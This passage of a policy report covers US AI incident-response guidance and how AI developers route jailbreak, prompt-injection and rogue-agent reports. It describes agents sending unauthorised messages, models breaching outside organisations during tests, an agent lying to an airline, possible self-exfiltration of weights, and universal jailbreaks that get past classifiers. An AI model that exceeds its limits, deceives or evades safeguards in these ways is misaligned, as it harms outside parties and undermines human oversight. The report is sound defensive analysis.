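Most of this applies to accidents as well as intrusions. Suppose a hospital buys a chatbot from a reseller that gets the model from a large developer and runs it on a third company's servers. After a patient receives a dangerous answer, the hospital asks the same question ten times and gets ten safe answers. It now needs the original conversation and the exact version of the model, but it may have no right to either. Participants therefore asked for contracts that give customers a right to notice, to evidence and to audits. A hospital could ask for such terms now, without waiting for NIST.

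Responders want companies to keep prompts, answers and records of what an agent did as evidence, but those records may hold sensitive information. This is especially hard when a chatbot encourages self-harm, because the conversation that would explain the failure may be very private.

The main plan is to revise SP 800-61, NIST's incident response guidance. According to MeriTalk, NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a "possible Part B" on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. The phrase "may cause" is broader than the wording of the definition from May, and could cover the case of the health company that caught its mistake in time. NIST hasn't committed to Part B, and the road map has no deadlines for any of its guidance.

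Putting both parts in SP 800-61 would have a real advantage because response teams across the country already use it. A handler who found no sign of an intruder in a chatbot case could turn from Part A to Part B instead of closing the ticket. A separate document on malfunctions might be easier for product and safety staff to use, but the security handler who takes the first call may never open it.

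The other plans include work on tracing what an AI system did and a community of interest that would run exercises and compare experiences. NIST may also revise SP 800-92, its guidance on logs, and SP 800-150, its guidance on sharing threat information. SP 800-150 would need more revision than SP 800-92 to cover accidents, because a bad dosage table isn't a threat in the security sense. NIST also wants to clarify how developers, users, and the companies that deploy the models should divide the work.

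### The October key practices

NIST finished guidance on one kind of incident much sooner. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced AI agents. The practices are divided into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. To contain an incident, it broadly advises companies to restrict what agents can reach, watch them closely, be able to stop them quickly and check the safeguards before restarting them.

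The agencies built the practices around a new term, the "SI control incident", or control incident for short. It has four elements:

- One or more AI agents take an action. An agent here is a system that can act by itself in pursuit of a goal it has been given, so a model that only answers questions doesn't obviously count.
- The action is significant.
- It is uninstructed, meaning that neither the agent's operator nor any "adversarial source" directed it.
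- It compromises rules, controls or security measures that the operator set to limit the task or to keep humans in charge. The rules can be implicit.

An incident can meet this definition even if it harms nobody and stays inside the company. The unauthorised messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged in May 2026 would probably have met it, weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff would then have had a name for what they were seeing and a reason to treat it as an incident rather than just a fault in one service.

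Including implicit rules makes sense, because no operator can write down everything an agent mustn't do. But people can disagree about which implicit rules count. For example, an operator might tell an agent to book the cheapest flight, and the agent might falsely claim a student discount. Most people would say there was an implicit rule against lying to the airline. It is less obvious that this rule defines the task or protects human oversight, as the definition requires.

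"Significant" is even vaguer. The agencies expect severity to depend on what the agent did and how much it affected, but they leave severity scores for future work and tell each company to set its own criteria until then. Two developers could see the same behaviour and disagree in good faith about whether it should be reported.

A near-miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An example is engineers discovering that a test agent was able to reach the company's payroll system for a week, but its logs show that it never tried. MITRE's scheme didn't clearly call for reports of such events. The near-miss category covers only agents that might have exceeded their limits, so the health company's bad dosage table still doesn't fit.

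Some real cases are hard to classify. Anthropic's models broke into outside companies during security tests that the models had been told were offline simulations. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. The models had instructions to hack something, so a strict reader could call the break-ins instructed, but no one had told them to hack those particular companies. The agencies list exploiting a misconfiguration "introduced by human error" among their examples of control incidents, which suggests that they would want such cases reported.

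### Why a malicious prompt doesn't count

NIST, NSA and CISA treat an agent's action as instructed if an attacker directed it, even when the action goes beyond what the agent's operator wanted. For example, an agent might read a web page containing hidden instructions to send its user's files to a stranger, and obey them. The agencies also treat actions as instructed when they come from a deliberate backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that a particular input triggers.

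The agencies seem to have made this a separate category to distinguish the source of an incident from its target. In a cybersecurity incident, the target is a system or its information, whereas in a control incident the AI is the source. An agent that obeys a stranger's hidden text has been the target of an attack, so ordinary security work already covers it, and the company's first job is to find the malicious page and block it. When an agent takes the files unprompted, there is no page to block, and the company has to investigate what in the task or the training led it to do so.

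This distinction is reasonable once everyone knows the facts, but they usually won't know them when an incident is first discovered. An operator who sees that an agent has sent files to an unknown address has to search everything the agent read before ruling out a hidden instruction. The health company had the same difficulty telling poisoned data from a faulty update. A security team and the people who trained the agent would both need to be involved until the search was finished.

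Mixed cases are also possible. Hidden text might tell an agent to copy one file, and the agent might then delete the logs without anyone suggesting it. The agencies write only that instructed actions are not the "primary cause" of a control incident, so the deletion could still count as a control incident on its own.

The NSA's press release (2026) makes this a little less clear. It describes control incidents as significant actions with "real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". An agent that obeys a hidden prompt acts outside its user's intent, so it would qualify under that wording. The messages between OpenAI's agents might not qualify, because they stayed inside the company at first. Many managers will read only the press release, but a company should use the definition in the practices themselves.

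### Two reports about one event

The two types of incident can happen together. Suppose a developer is testing an agent on medical research, and the agent uses a password it found to enter a hospital's server. The hospital has had a cybersecurity incident and the developer has had a control incident.

According to National Law Review's summary, the practices would have the developer notify the hospital and any other organisation whose systems the agent used, and give their responders a timeline and transcripts. The developer should also make any legally required reports, including cybersecurity reports to CISA. It should then voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center about the agent's behaviour.

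| | Cybersecurity report | Voluntary report on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | CISA, and law enforcement where the law requires it | CAISSI and the NSA's centre |
| Main subject | The compromised system: how the agent got in and what it reached | The unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them |
| Near-misses | Generally outside the pending federal rule, which requires actual jeopardy | Welcome |

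The second report is more unusual because no security body in the United States had a form for reporting why a model did something. If agents from five developers used passwords they had come across, CISA would have seen break-ins at five unrelated organisations. If the developers also reported the cases to CAISSI, its staff could look for something they had in common, perhaps a way of scoring tests that rewards finishing by any means.

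Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* noted in November that only federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to CISA. A private developer may have to report to other authorities, such as California's emergency office, but reporting to CISA is voluntary for now. The pending CIRCIA rule will require many companies to report, but National Law Review describes the duty as falling on a company that "experiences" a cyber incident. That clearly includes the hospital, but it is much less clear that it includes a developer whose agent did the damage elsewhere.

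If an agent makes a payment nobody asked for, there may be no cybersecurity report, because no one has broken into anything. The voluntary report could be the only one that reaches the federal government.

Lawyers may be the main obstacle to developers explaining these incidents to CAISSI. National Law Review notes that the practices don't address legal privilege, which can keep a company's communications with its lawyers out of court, and recommends putting investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. This is good advice for the company, but CAISSI wants to know why the agent did what it did, and that explanation is what a lawyer would most like to keep privileged. The 2015 sharing law may not help much, because an account of an agent's reasoning isn't obviously a threat indicator. A separate programme for critical infrastructure information can protect voluntary reports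 to CISA from public disclosure, so developers will want to know whether NIST can offer anything similar.

Ignoring the practices is also risky for a company, even though they are voluntary. A National Law Review article predicts that they will become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, and that the new definitions will appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits.

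### Sorting four cases

The categories from May and the definitions from October don't line up exactly, so a case has to go through both.

| Case | Category proposed in May | Control incident? | US guidance on responding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief steals a developer's model weights | AI cybersecurity incident | No, a person took them | SP 800-61 and CISA's playbook; later Part A |
| A malicious prompt makes an agent send out customer files | AI cybersecurity incident | No, an attacker directed it | The same |
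| An agent makes an unauthorised payment unprompted | AI-induced incident, if it causes harm | Yes, if the payment is significant and breaks the operator's limits | The key practices, written mainly for training and testing |
| A chatbot encourages a user to harm themselves | AI-induced incident, if harm follows | Almost certainly not | None from NIST; perhaps Part B |

Model theft by a person is the easiest of these for a security team to handle. If an agent copied its own weights to an outside server without being told to, that would be a control incident and quite possibly a cybersecurity incident too. The agencies tell developers to pay particular attention to that possibility.

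The payment is one of the agencies' examples. Their advice would fit best if the payment happened during a test, where the developer has the agent's records and can stop every copy. If the agent works in a company's accounts department, the practices "may also apply". The company can stop the agent and call the bank, but it can't retrain the model and may not be able to see its reasoning.

There is still no federal guidance on responding to the chatbot that encourages self-harm. NIST named the problem in May, and the working definition would cover it once someone came to harm. The October practices don't cover it because the chatbot, though it performs badly, hasn't gone beyond its task of talking to people or escaped human control. The same is true of the health chatbot with the misplaced decimal point.

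Staff at a chatbot company could still use parts of the practices. They could save the conversation and the model version, check whether other users received similar answers, and decide in advance who may withdraw the model. But they would lack advice on harder questions, such as how to contact a user who may be in danger, when to involve emergency services, and how many bad conversations justify withdrawing a service that millions of people find useful. NIST would need doctors and crisis counsellors to help answer these questions, and as a standards body it probably has few of either.

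### Whether the practices neglect victims

The sharpest criticism of the practices so far comes from the co-founder and chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security vendor. He argues in TechRadar that they serve the companies that build agents and leave the victims exposed. He counts about 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and believes the true number is over 80. About half reached an outside party. None of the victims he lists was training or testing an agent at the time, so none belonged to the document's main audience.

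His best point is that victims may learn of a breach too late to save the evidence. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. Under that policy, a victim in Australia's position would have had six days left to save them, and the three companies might have had nothing to save. He advises keeping logs for longer, giving each agent its own credentials that the company can cancel, and making sure that AI developers know whom to contact. This advice is useful, though it also creates work for firms like his.

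He also objects to the exclusion of malicious prompts. For a company that uses agents every day, a hidden instruction in an e-mail may well be more likely than an agent acting by itself. But the exclusion only means that such a case isn't a *control* incident; it is still a cybersecurity incident, and existing guidance applies.

The agencies can reply that they never claimed to cover everyone. They wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The Vanguard USA quotes CISA as saying the guidance is aimed particularly at "pre-deployment, cutting edge" agents with reduced safeguards. Victims also have guidance, because from their side an agent's break-in is an intrusion like any other. The Mitiga executive accepts this when he tells them to report it to CISA as an intrusion. He also acknowledges that NIST plans to work on agentic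 systems in later phases.

This reply is mostly convincing. The Hugging Face case showed that a well-prepared victim can respond to an agent with ordinary security methods but lacks information that only the developer has. Hugging Face also didn't know whom to call in July. Two of the practices directly address these gaps by having developers notify the organisations their agents affected and set up a channel for outsiders to report problems.

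Judging by National Law Review's summary, the practices appear to set no deadline for the notice, and they are voluntary, so a developer that ignores them breaks no rule. The NSA has also weakened the argument that the practices are limited in scope by encouraging "all organizations utilizing SI" to adopt them. The document is written for people who train models, not for users such as an accounts department. If the agencies want every user of AI to follow their guidance, the Mitiga executive is right that they need a version for those users.

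### The White House task force

Any firmer duty to report would probably have to come from Congress or the White House. A Senate bill would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents, according to The Vanguard USA. The White House has given the job to a task force that President Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, the day before the key practices came out. Its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but no new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting.

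Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary and a vice chair of the task force, is responsible for building a reporting system for AI developers. It should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues. The first three are security problems, so developers would have to report an agent's unprompted payment or a chatbot's dangerous advice under "other issues".

The task force met again on 12 November. According to CNA, the Singapore broadcaster, Michael described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. The word "safety" is more promising than any in October's list, although no definition of a safety incident accompanied it. The members also discussed how to get banks, energy companies and other critical infrastructure operators to report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

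*توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, from the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, relays a Bloomberg report that the offer was made to AI companies. An unnamed official said that the task force had urged agencies to limit legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, perhaps longer, so that AI companies would report serious ones. Bloomberg saw this as a change from October, when the same task force threatened unspecified consequences.

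The change is probably wise, because threatening developers gives them a reason to stop searching their old records for break-ins. But an agency can only promise to hold back its own enforcement, and patients could still sue. The official also described the offer as applying to cybersecurity incidents, so it might not help a company whose chatbot is dangerous when no intruder was involved.

On 3 December, task force members met six companies that had signed September's voluntary White House accord on AI. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed that by 31 December each company would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and would announce how it will keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". Each company must also have minimum internal standards in place by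 31 January 2027.

These controls might prevent some control incidents, and an auditor might find others that a company had missed. None of the dates applies to Michael's reporting standard. If the task force's 120 days run from its meeting on 15 October, it has until 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle AI, including whether developers must report a control incident to anyone.

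## Where safety and security teams disagree over who is responsible

An AI developer's security staff protect its systems from intruders, while its safety staff try to keep its models from doing harm. It is less clear which team should handle jailbreaks or agents that go beyond their tasks, as in the control incidents that US agencies defined in October. Both look like security problems because a user or an agent has got past a limit, but that limit is at least partly in the model's training, which a security team usually can't change.

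### Four companies' rules for jailbreaks

Companies rarely publish how they divide incidents between teams, but their bug bounties give some idea. A bug bounty pays outsiders who report flaws, so the company has to tell them what to report and where.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all want to hear from a researcher who finds a prompt that makes a chatbot explain how to make a poison, but none would normally pay for the report under its general public bounty. The rules in the table come from Anthropic's bounty policy of May 2026, Microsoft's rules for AI products, a 2025 copy of OpenAI's security bounty and, for Google, SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

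| Company | What the bounty leaves out | Where the report goes instead |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations | A separate e-mail address for model safety |
| Google | Jailbreaks, prompt injections, alignment issues | Google encourages reports but doesn't reward them under this programme |
| Microsoft | Problems with a model's content; prompt injections that affect only the attacker | The company's security response centre, under the heading "AI derived harm" |
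| OpenAI | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations | A form for feedback on model behaviour |

Microsoft is the only one of the four that clearly sends the poison prompt to its security response centre. The researcher can therefore report any problem to one place, although Microsoft then assesses content problems separately from security flaws. But Microsoft asks people to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI. Someone who jailbreaks a Microsoft assistant may not know whose safeguard failed, and could easily report it to the wrong company.

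OpenAI added a Safety Bug Bounty to its security bounty on 25 March 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that staff from both programmes would triage the reports and might move them between programmes depending on "scope and ownership". This is the clearest public example of joint triage among the four companies. Like the security programme, the safety programme excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix.

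### The reasons for leaving jailbreaks out

Google's 2024 post *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives the fullest explanation. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so it is hard to say how much it hurts other users. It is also hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters because Google pays only the first person to report a bug. A model may also have an infinite number of jailbreaks, so fixing them all may be impossible.

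The first reason is the weakest for the poison prompt, because the user might poison someone even though nobody else's account is at risk. Microsoft applies a similar test when it excludes prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone but the attacker. The test makes sense for stolen data, where the victim is another user of the service, but it doesn't cover harm to people who have never used the chatbot.

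The other two reasons are more convincing. OpenAI makes much the same point in its security bounty, which describes model safety issues as "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Fixing them often takes substantial research, and OpenAI wants the reports to reach the researchers who can do it. There is also some theoretical support, as NIST credits its researcher Apostol Vassilev with a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adaptive adversarial prompt.

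But these are mainly reasons not to pay for each jailbreak, and they don't settle who should respond to one. Companies can't stop every phishing email either, but their security teams still investigate phishing, block what they can and warn staff. If the poison prompt starts spreading on a public forum, somebody at the company has to decide that day whether to add a filter or restrict the model, and a feedback form may not reach anyone with that authority.

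Google also said its staff may be unable to reproduce bad behaviour even from a clear video of it, a problem that would affect whichever team took the report. Staff may be making a mistake, the report may be wrong, or the behaviour may occur only once in a hundred attempts. A security analyst might reasonably close a report that staff can't reproduce, while a safety researcher might run the prompt a few hundred more times.

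The division also affects which flaws enter public records. OpenAI (2025) can assign CVE numbers to vulnerabilities in its own products. It limits them to technical flaws that could compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability. Jailbreaks, hallucinations and ways around its content policies are excluded. This exclusion probably matters less than it seems, because OpenAI generally doesn't reserve numbers for flaws on its own servers either. A hospital that relies on CVE lists would therefore miss many flaws in ChatGPT even if OpenAI treated every jailbreak as a vulnerability.

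### The jailbreaks that companies do pay for

OpenAI and Anthropic both run private programmes that pay for certain jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works across many different requests. The jailbreak must get past the company's classifiers, separate AI systems that block dangerous exchanges, and produce detailed answers to a set of questions about biological threats. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak on a similar biological test to $50,000.

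These programmes avoid most of Google's objections. Each company measures a jailbreak's success against a fixed set of questions and pays only for universal jailbreaks, which are presumably much rarer than ordinary ones. Anthropic also requires them to be new. So companies can judge jailbreaks much as they judge security flaws if they define the harm narrowly enough. The poison prompt would probably still earn nothing, because it concerns one chemical question.

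The drawback of these private programmes is secrecy. Both companies make participants sign non-disclosure agreements, and Anthropic's participants need its express permission to disclose even a jailbreak that the company has fixed. CERT/CC, by contrast, publicly disclosed in its 2025 notes that nearly the same jailbreaks worked on several companies' products. A participant who suspects that a rival company's model has the same weakness may need permission before warning anyone.

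Anthropic has gone further with jailbreaks that help people hack. It invites security researchers to report those they find in its Claude Fable 5 model, and it has drafted a severity scale for them. The company scores each jailbreak on four questions:

- *Capability gain:* how far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- *Breadth:* how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work on?
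- *Ease of weaponization:* how much effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- *Discoverability:* how easily could an attacker find out about it?

Anthropic adds up the scores to give each jailbreak a level from 0 to 4. Reviewers can raise the level but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak stays at level 0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been severe, but one that led a model to find it today would score zero because every scanner already detects it.

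This approach applies severity scoring, a security practice, to a failure that the company's main bounty program sends to a different team. It could help safety and security staff agree on how urgent a report is before they agree on who is responsible for it. But it covers only hacking, and scoring a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to encourage self-harm would require different questions.

### A dispute over one jailbreak

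The clearest public disagreement about a jailbreak was between Anthropic and the US government. On 12 June 2026 the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

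Anthropic said in a statement that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic had reviewed a report of such a jailbreak and concluded that other companies' models could already do what the jailbreak unlocked. On Anthropic's later scale, the capability gain would be zero or close to it.

Officials may have had information that Anthropic lacked, or may have cared less about what other models could do. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in a scale that compares its models with competitors' models, since it had just lost more than two weeks of business. The company presents the scale as a draft and has asked governments and outside researchers to criticise it. An independent body would be a better choice to score a disputed case, but none appears to have that job.

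### An agent that goes beyond its task

OpenAI treats harmful actions by agents differently from jailbreaks. Its Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports of an agent doing something harmful if the researcher can show "plausible and material harm". It also accepts reports of text from a third party hijacking a user's agent, if the attack works at least half the time. Reports of flaws that let someone access data beyond their permissions belong in the security programme instead.

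If hidden instructions on a web page cause an agent to send its user's files to a stranger, the incident would fall under OpenAI's safety programme. NIST would call it a cybersecurity incident because an attacker directed the agent. It might also qualify for a security bounty under Microsoft's rules, since it harms someone other than the attacker. Each approach is reasonable, but a company that uses agents from both OpenAI and Microsoft might have to report the same kind of attack to OpenAI's safety programme and Microsoft's security programme.

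When nobody has tricked the agent, safety and security teams disagree about what caused the incident. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests that were meant to be offline. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet.

There are two explanations for this, and each would lead to different repairs:

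| | A faulty test setup | The models' own conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Why could the test machines reach the internet? | Did the models have signs that the targets were real, and did they carry on anyway? |
| Evidence | Network settings and the agreement with the testing partner | Records of what the models did and how they reasoned |
| Likely repair | Block outside connections and have someone check before each test | Train models to stop when a target seems real, and test whether they do |
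| Remaining danger | The models may behave the same way when another safeguard fails | Staff may connect another test to the internet by mistake |

The security repair should come first because it is quicker and protects outsiders from every model in the test. The safety explanation depends on what the models could have known. Even if they were told that no outsiders would be affected, they should have stopped on seeing signs to the contrary. If there were no such signs, the faulty setup explains most of what happened. But if the models ignored several, sealing the network would not fix their willingness to continue, which is the more worrying problem.

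In its follow-up of 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Halting the evaluations mostly fits the security explanation. Pausing the training environments could fit both explanations, since it keeps agents away from outside systems and gives staff time to examine what the training rewards. Anthropic didn't have to choose between the explanations, and choosing would have been unwise.

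A company that accepts only the security explanation may restart tests too soon, as OpenAI did in July 2026, when its agents were back on the internet a day after the tests resumed. Requiring both the safety and security teams to approve a restart would make this less likely.

### How much disagreement is public

The bounty rules contain no evidence that safety and security teams at these companies have argued over an incident. OpenAI's rules allow reports to be moved between teams, which implies that staff don't always know at first who should own one, but they may settle it with a short message. An older copy of Anthropic's disclosure policy directed jailbreak reports to its user safety address, while the current bounty rules give an address specifically for model bugs. The change could reflect a debate about who should handle these reports, or just an increase in e-mail.

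There is better evidence of teams failing to pass on information than of teams disagreeing over who is responsible. In July 2026, OpenAI's incident response leaders didn't know about the agents' message board, although an internal team had noticed unauthorised messages between agents weeks earlier. Such a failure may also be more dangerous than a disagreement, because two teams that both want a case will at least look at it.

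Outside researchers have disagreed with the companies more openly. In 2024, Google summed up their message as "do more" and said it was reconsidering whether to reward reports of jailbreaks. It also planned grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks. Its new AI reward programme, launched a year later, put rewards for abuse and security problems in a single table, SecurityWeek reported, but still excluded jailbreaks.

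### Three ways to draw the line

Much of the disagreement over who is responsible depends on what people mean by security. OpenAI's CVE policy and CISA's playbook use the narrowest definition, in which a security problem has to threaten a security property and safety is a separate matter. This gives responders a fairly clear test once they know the cause of an incident, but until then they can't use it to decide who should investigate.

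Others think security teams can extend their existing methods to AI. Touhill, at Carnegie Mellon, argued that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities. Robert Saul manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services. In the abstract for his talk at NIST's May 2026 workshop, he called the work "not a new discipline" but the same planning cycle with new assets and new kinds of failure. His talk was about attacks, but his list of failures included silent drift in a model's behaviour, which can happen without an attacker.

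Saul's examples include decisions that security staff would need help making, such as whether to stop an agent halfway through a job, restore an earlier model or cut off a source of documents that other systems need. The engineers and data scientists who understand the model may never have taken part in an incident response, so he recommended including them in rehearsals.

Kyriakos Lambros, of the agent security company Zenity, argued that existing plans don't already cover AI, but that companies don't need entirely new ones either. NIST's programme lists four places where he thought the usual process breaks down when agents are involved. His points on containment and forensics resemble those in the workshop report. He also said that the warning signs may be in the model's reasoning, and that recovery requires both repairing the system and having evidence that the company has governed it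 properly.

A security team could probably handle containment and much of the forensics. It would need people who study model behaviour to interpret the model's reasoning and to judge whether a repaired model is safe to use again. This need is the strongest practical argument for joint teams, and it applies to the Anthropic incidents as much as to an attack. Joint work can slow people down, so one person still needs the power to stop the model while the teams look for the cause.

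NIST held a panel on the question, "Roles and Responsibilities in the Era of AI Agents". The moderator was Sanjay Rekhi of NIST's computer security division, who co-wrote its incident response guidance. The panelists were Vassilev, Ian Reynolds from Hugging Face's public policy staff, Jim Reavis of the Cloud Security Alliance, and Mikel Rodriguez of MITRE, who had earlier led a team at Google DeepMind working on secure deployment. Judging by their biographies, none was running model safety at an AI developer at the time. NIST's programme has no abstract for the panel, so it doesn't show whether the speakers agreed on who should do what.

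The rest of the programme was more mixed. The head of NIST's computer security division chaired the session on misuse and malfunction, and the head of an AI research division chaired the one on attacks. Google's speaker on misuse and malfunction worked in crisis response, not strictly in safety or security, and handled escalations involving the company's generative AI products. At a large company, a report of a dangerous chatbot may therefore go first to a crisis manager, who then has to bring in both teams.

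### Who does what in the CoSAI framework

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an open project under the standards body OASIS, gives more detailed advice on dividing the work in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). The framework's category of AI security incidents is very broad. It includes jailbreaks, harmless prompts that produce harmful output, and "Rogue Agentic AI", which the framework illustrates with an agent that closes a curtain when someone merely says thanks.

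The health chatbot with the misplaced decimal point could fit the second of these, because a patient asks an ordinary question and gets a harmful answer. CoSAI also recommends accepting user complaints and considering the effect on patients when deciding how serious a case is. On this reading, a security team would handle a case that CISA's playbook excludes.

CoSAI then assigns the work in a responsibility matrix, which distinguishes the person who does a task from the person accountable for it:

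| Task | Who does it | Who is accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | AI or machine-learning engineer | Incident commander |
| Investigate the technical cause | AI or machine-learning engineer | The same engineer |
| Take the model offline | AI or machine-learning engineer | Incident commander |
| Communicate with the public and other outsiders | Communications staff | Legal and compliance staff |
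| Write the post-mortem | AI or machine-learning engineer | Incident commander |

The matrix has no safety role. It has no separate role for a security analyst either, although the incident commander might well come from the security team. CoSAI offers the matrix as an example for companies to adapt, so a company could add a safety specialist. But CoSAI's longer list of people for the response team also leaves out safety specialists, though it includes data scientists, security analysts, lawyers and business staff.

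A second matrix covers maintaining automated playbooks in a security operations centre, the group that watches company systems for attacks. Its six roles are security architects, security operations, IT operations, service architects, developers and product managers. Product managers are accountable for each playbook's severity and priority, which could affect how quickly a case reaches someone senior. They know which failures would hurt customers, but they have a reason to keep a popular product running. OpenAI faced a similar tension in April 2025, when it gave encouraging user data more weight than its expert testers' doubts.

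CoSAI mentions safety when it divides work between companies. Developers and hosts of models should implement "safety alignment", while the organisations that use the models should detect incidents and check compliance. So a hospital would notice that a model had suggested a dangerous dose, and the developer would correct the model. This division is fair, but it doesn't specify who at the developer should decide whether the corrected model is safe.

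CoSAI's triage instructions could also lead responders to exclude incidents that its broad definition covers. Responders are told to confirm that an event is a security incident and classify it by type of attack. A handler who finds no attacker might close the dosage case at that point, even though CoSAI's own list seems to include it. CoSAI's suggested questions for investigators would help more, because one asks whether the system produced unexpected and potentially harmful content, which an investigator can answer without finding an attacker.

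If the case gets past triage, the first matrix creates a conflict of interest. The AI engineer who investigates the cause is also accountable for the investigation and writes the post-mortem, but may belong to the team that misplaced the decimal point. The incident commander is accountable for the post-mortem but may not know enough about training data or medicine to challenge it. A company could fix much of this by adding a safety specialist who reviews the investigation and has to approve the model before it goes back into use. For a health chatbot, the specialist should also have to consult a pharmacist.
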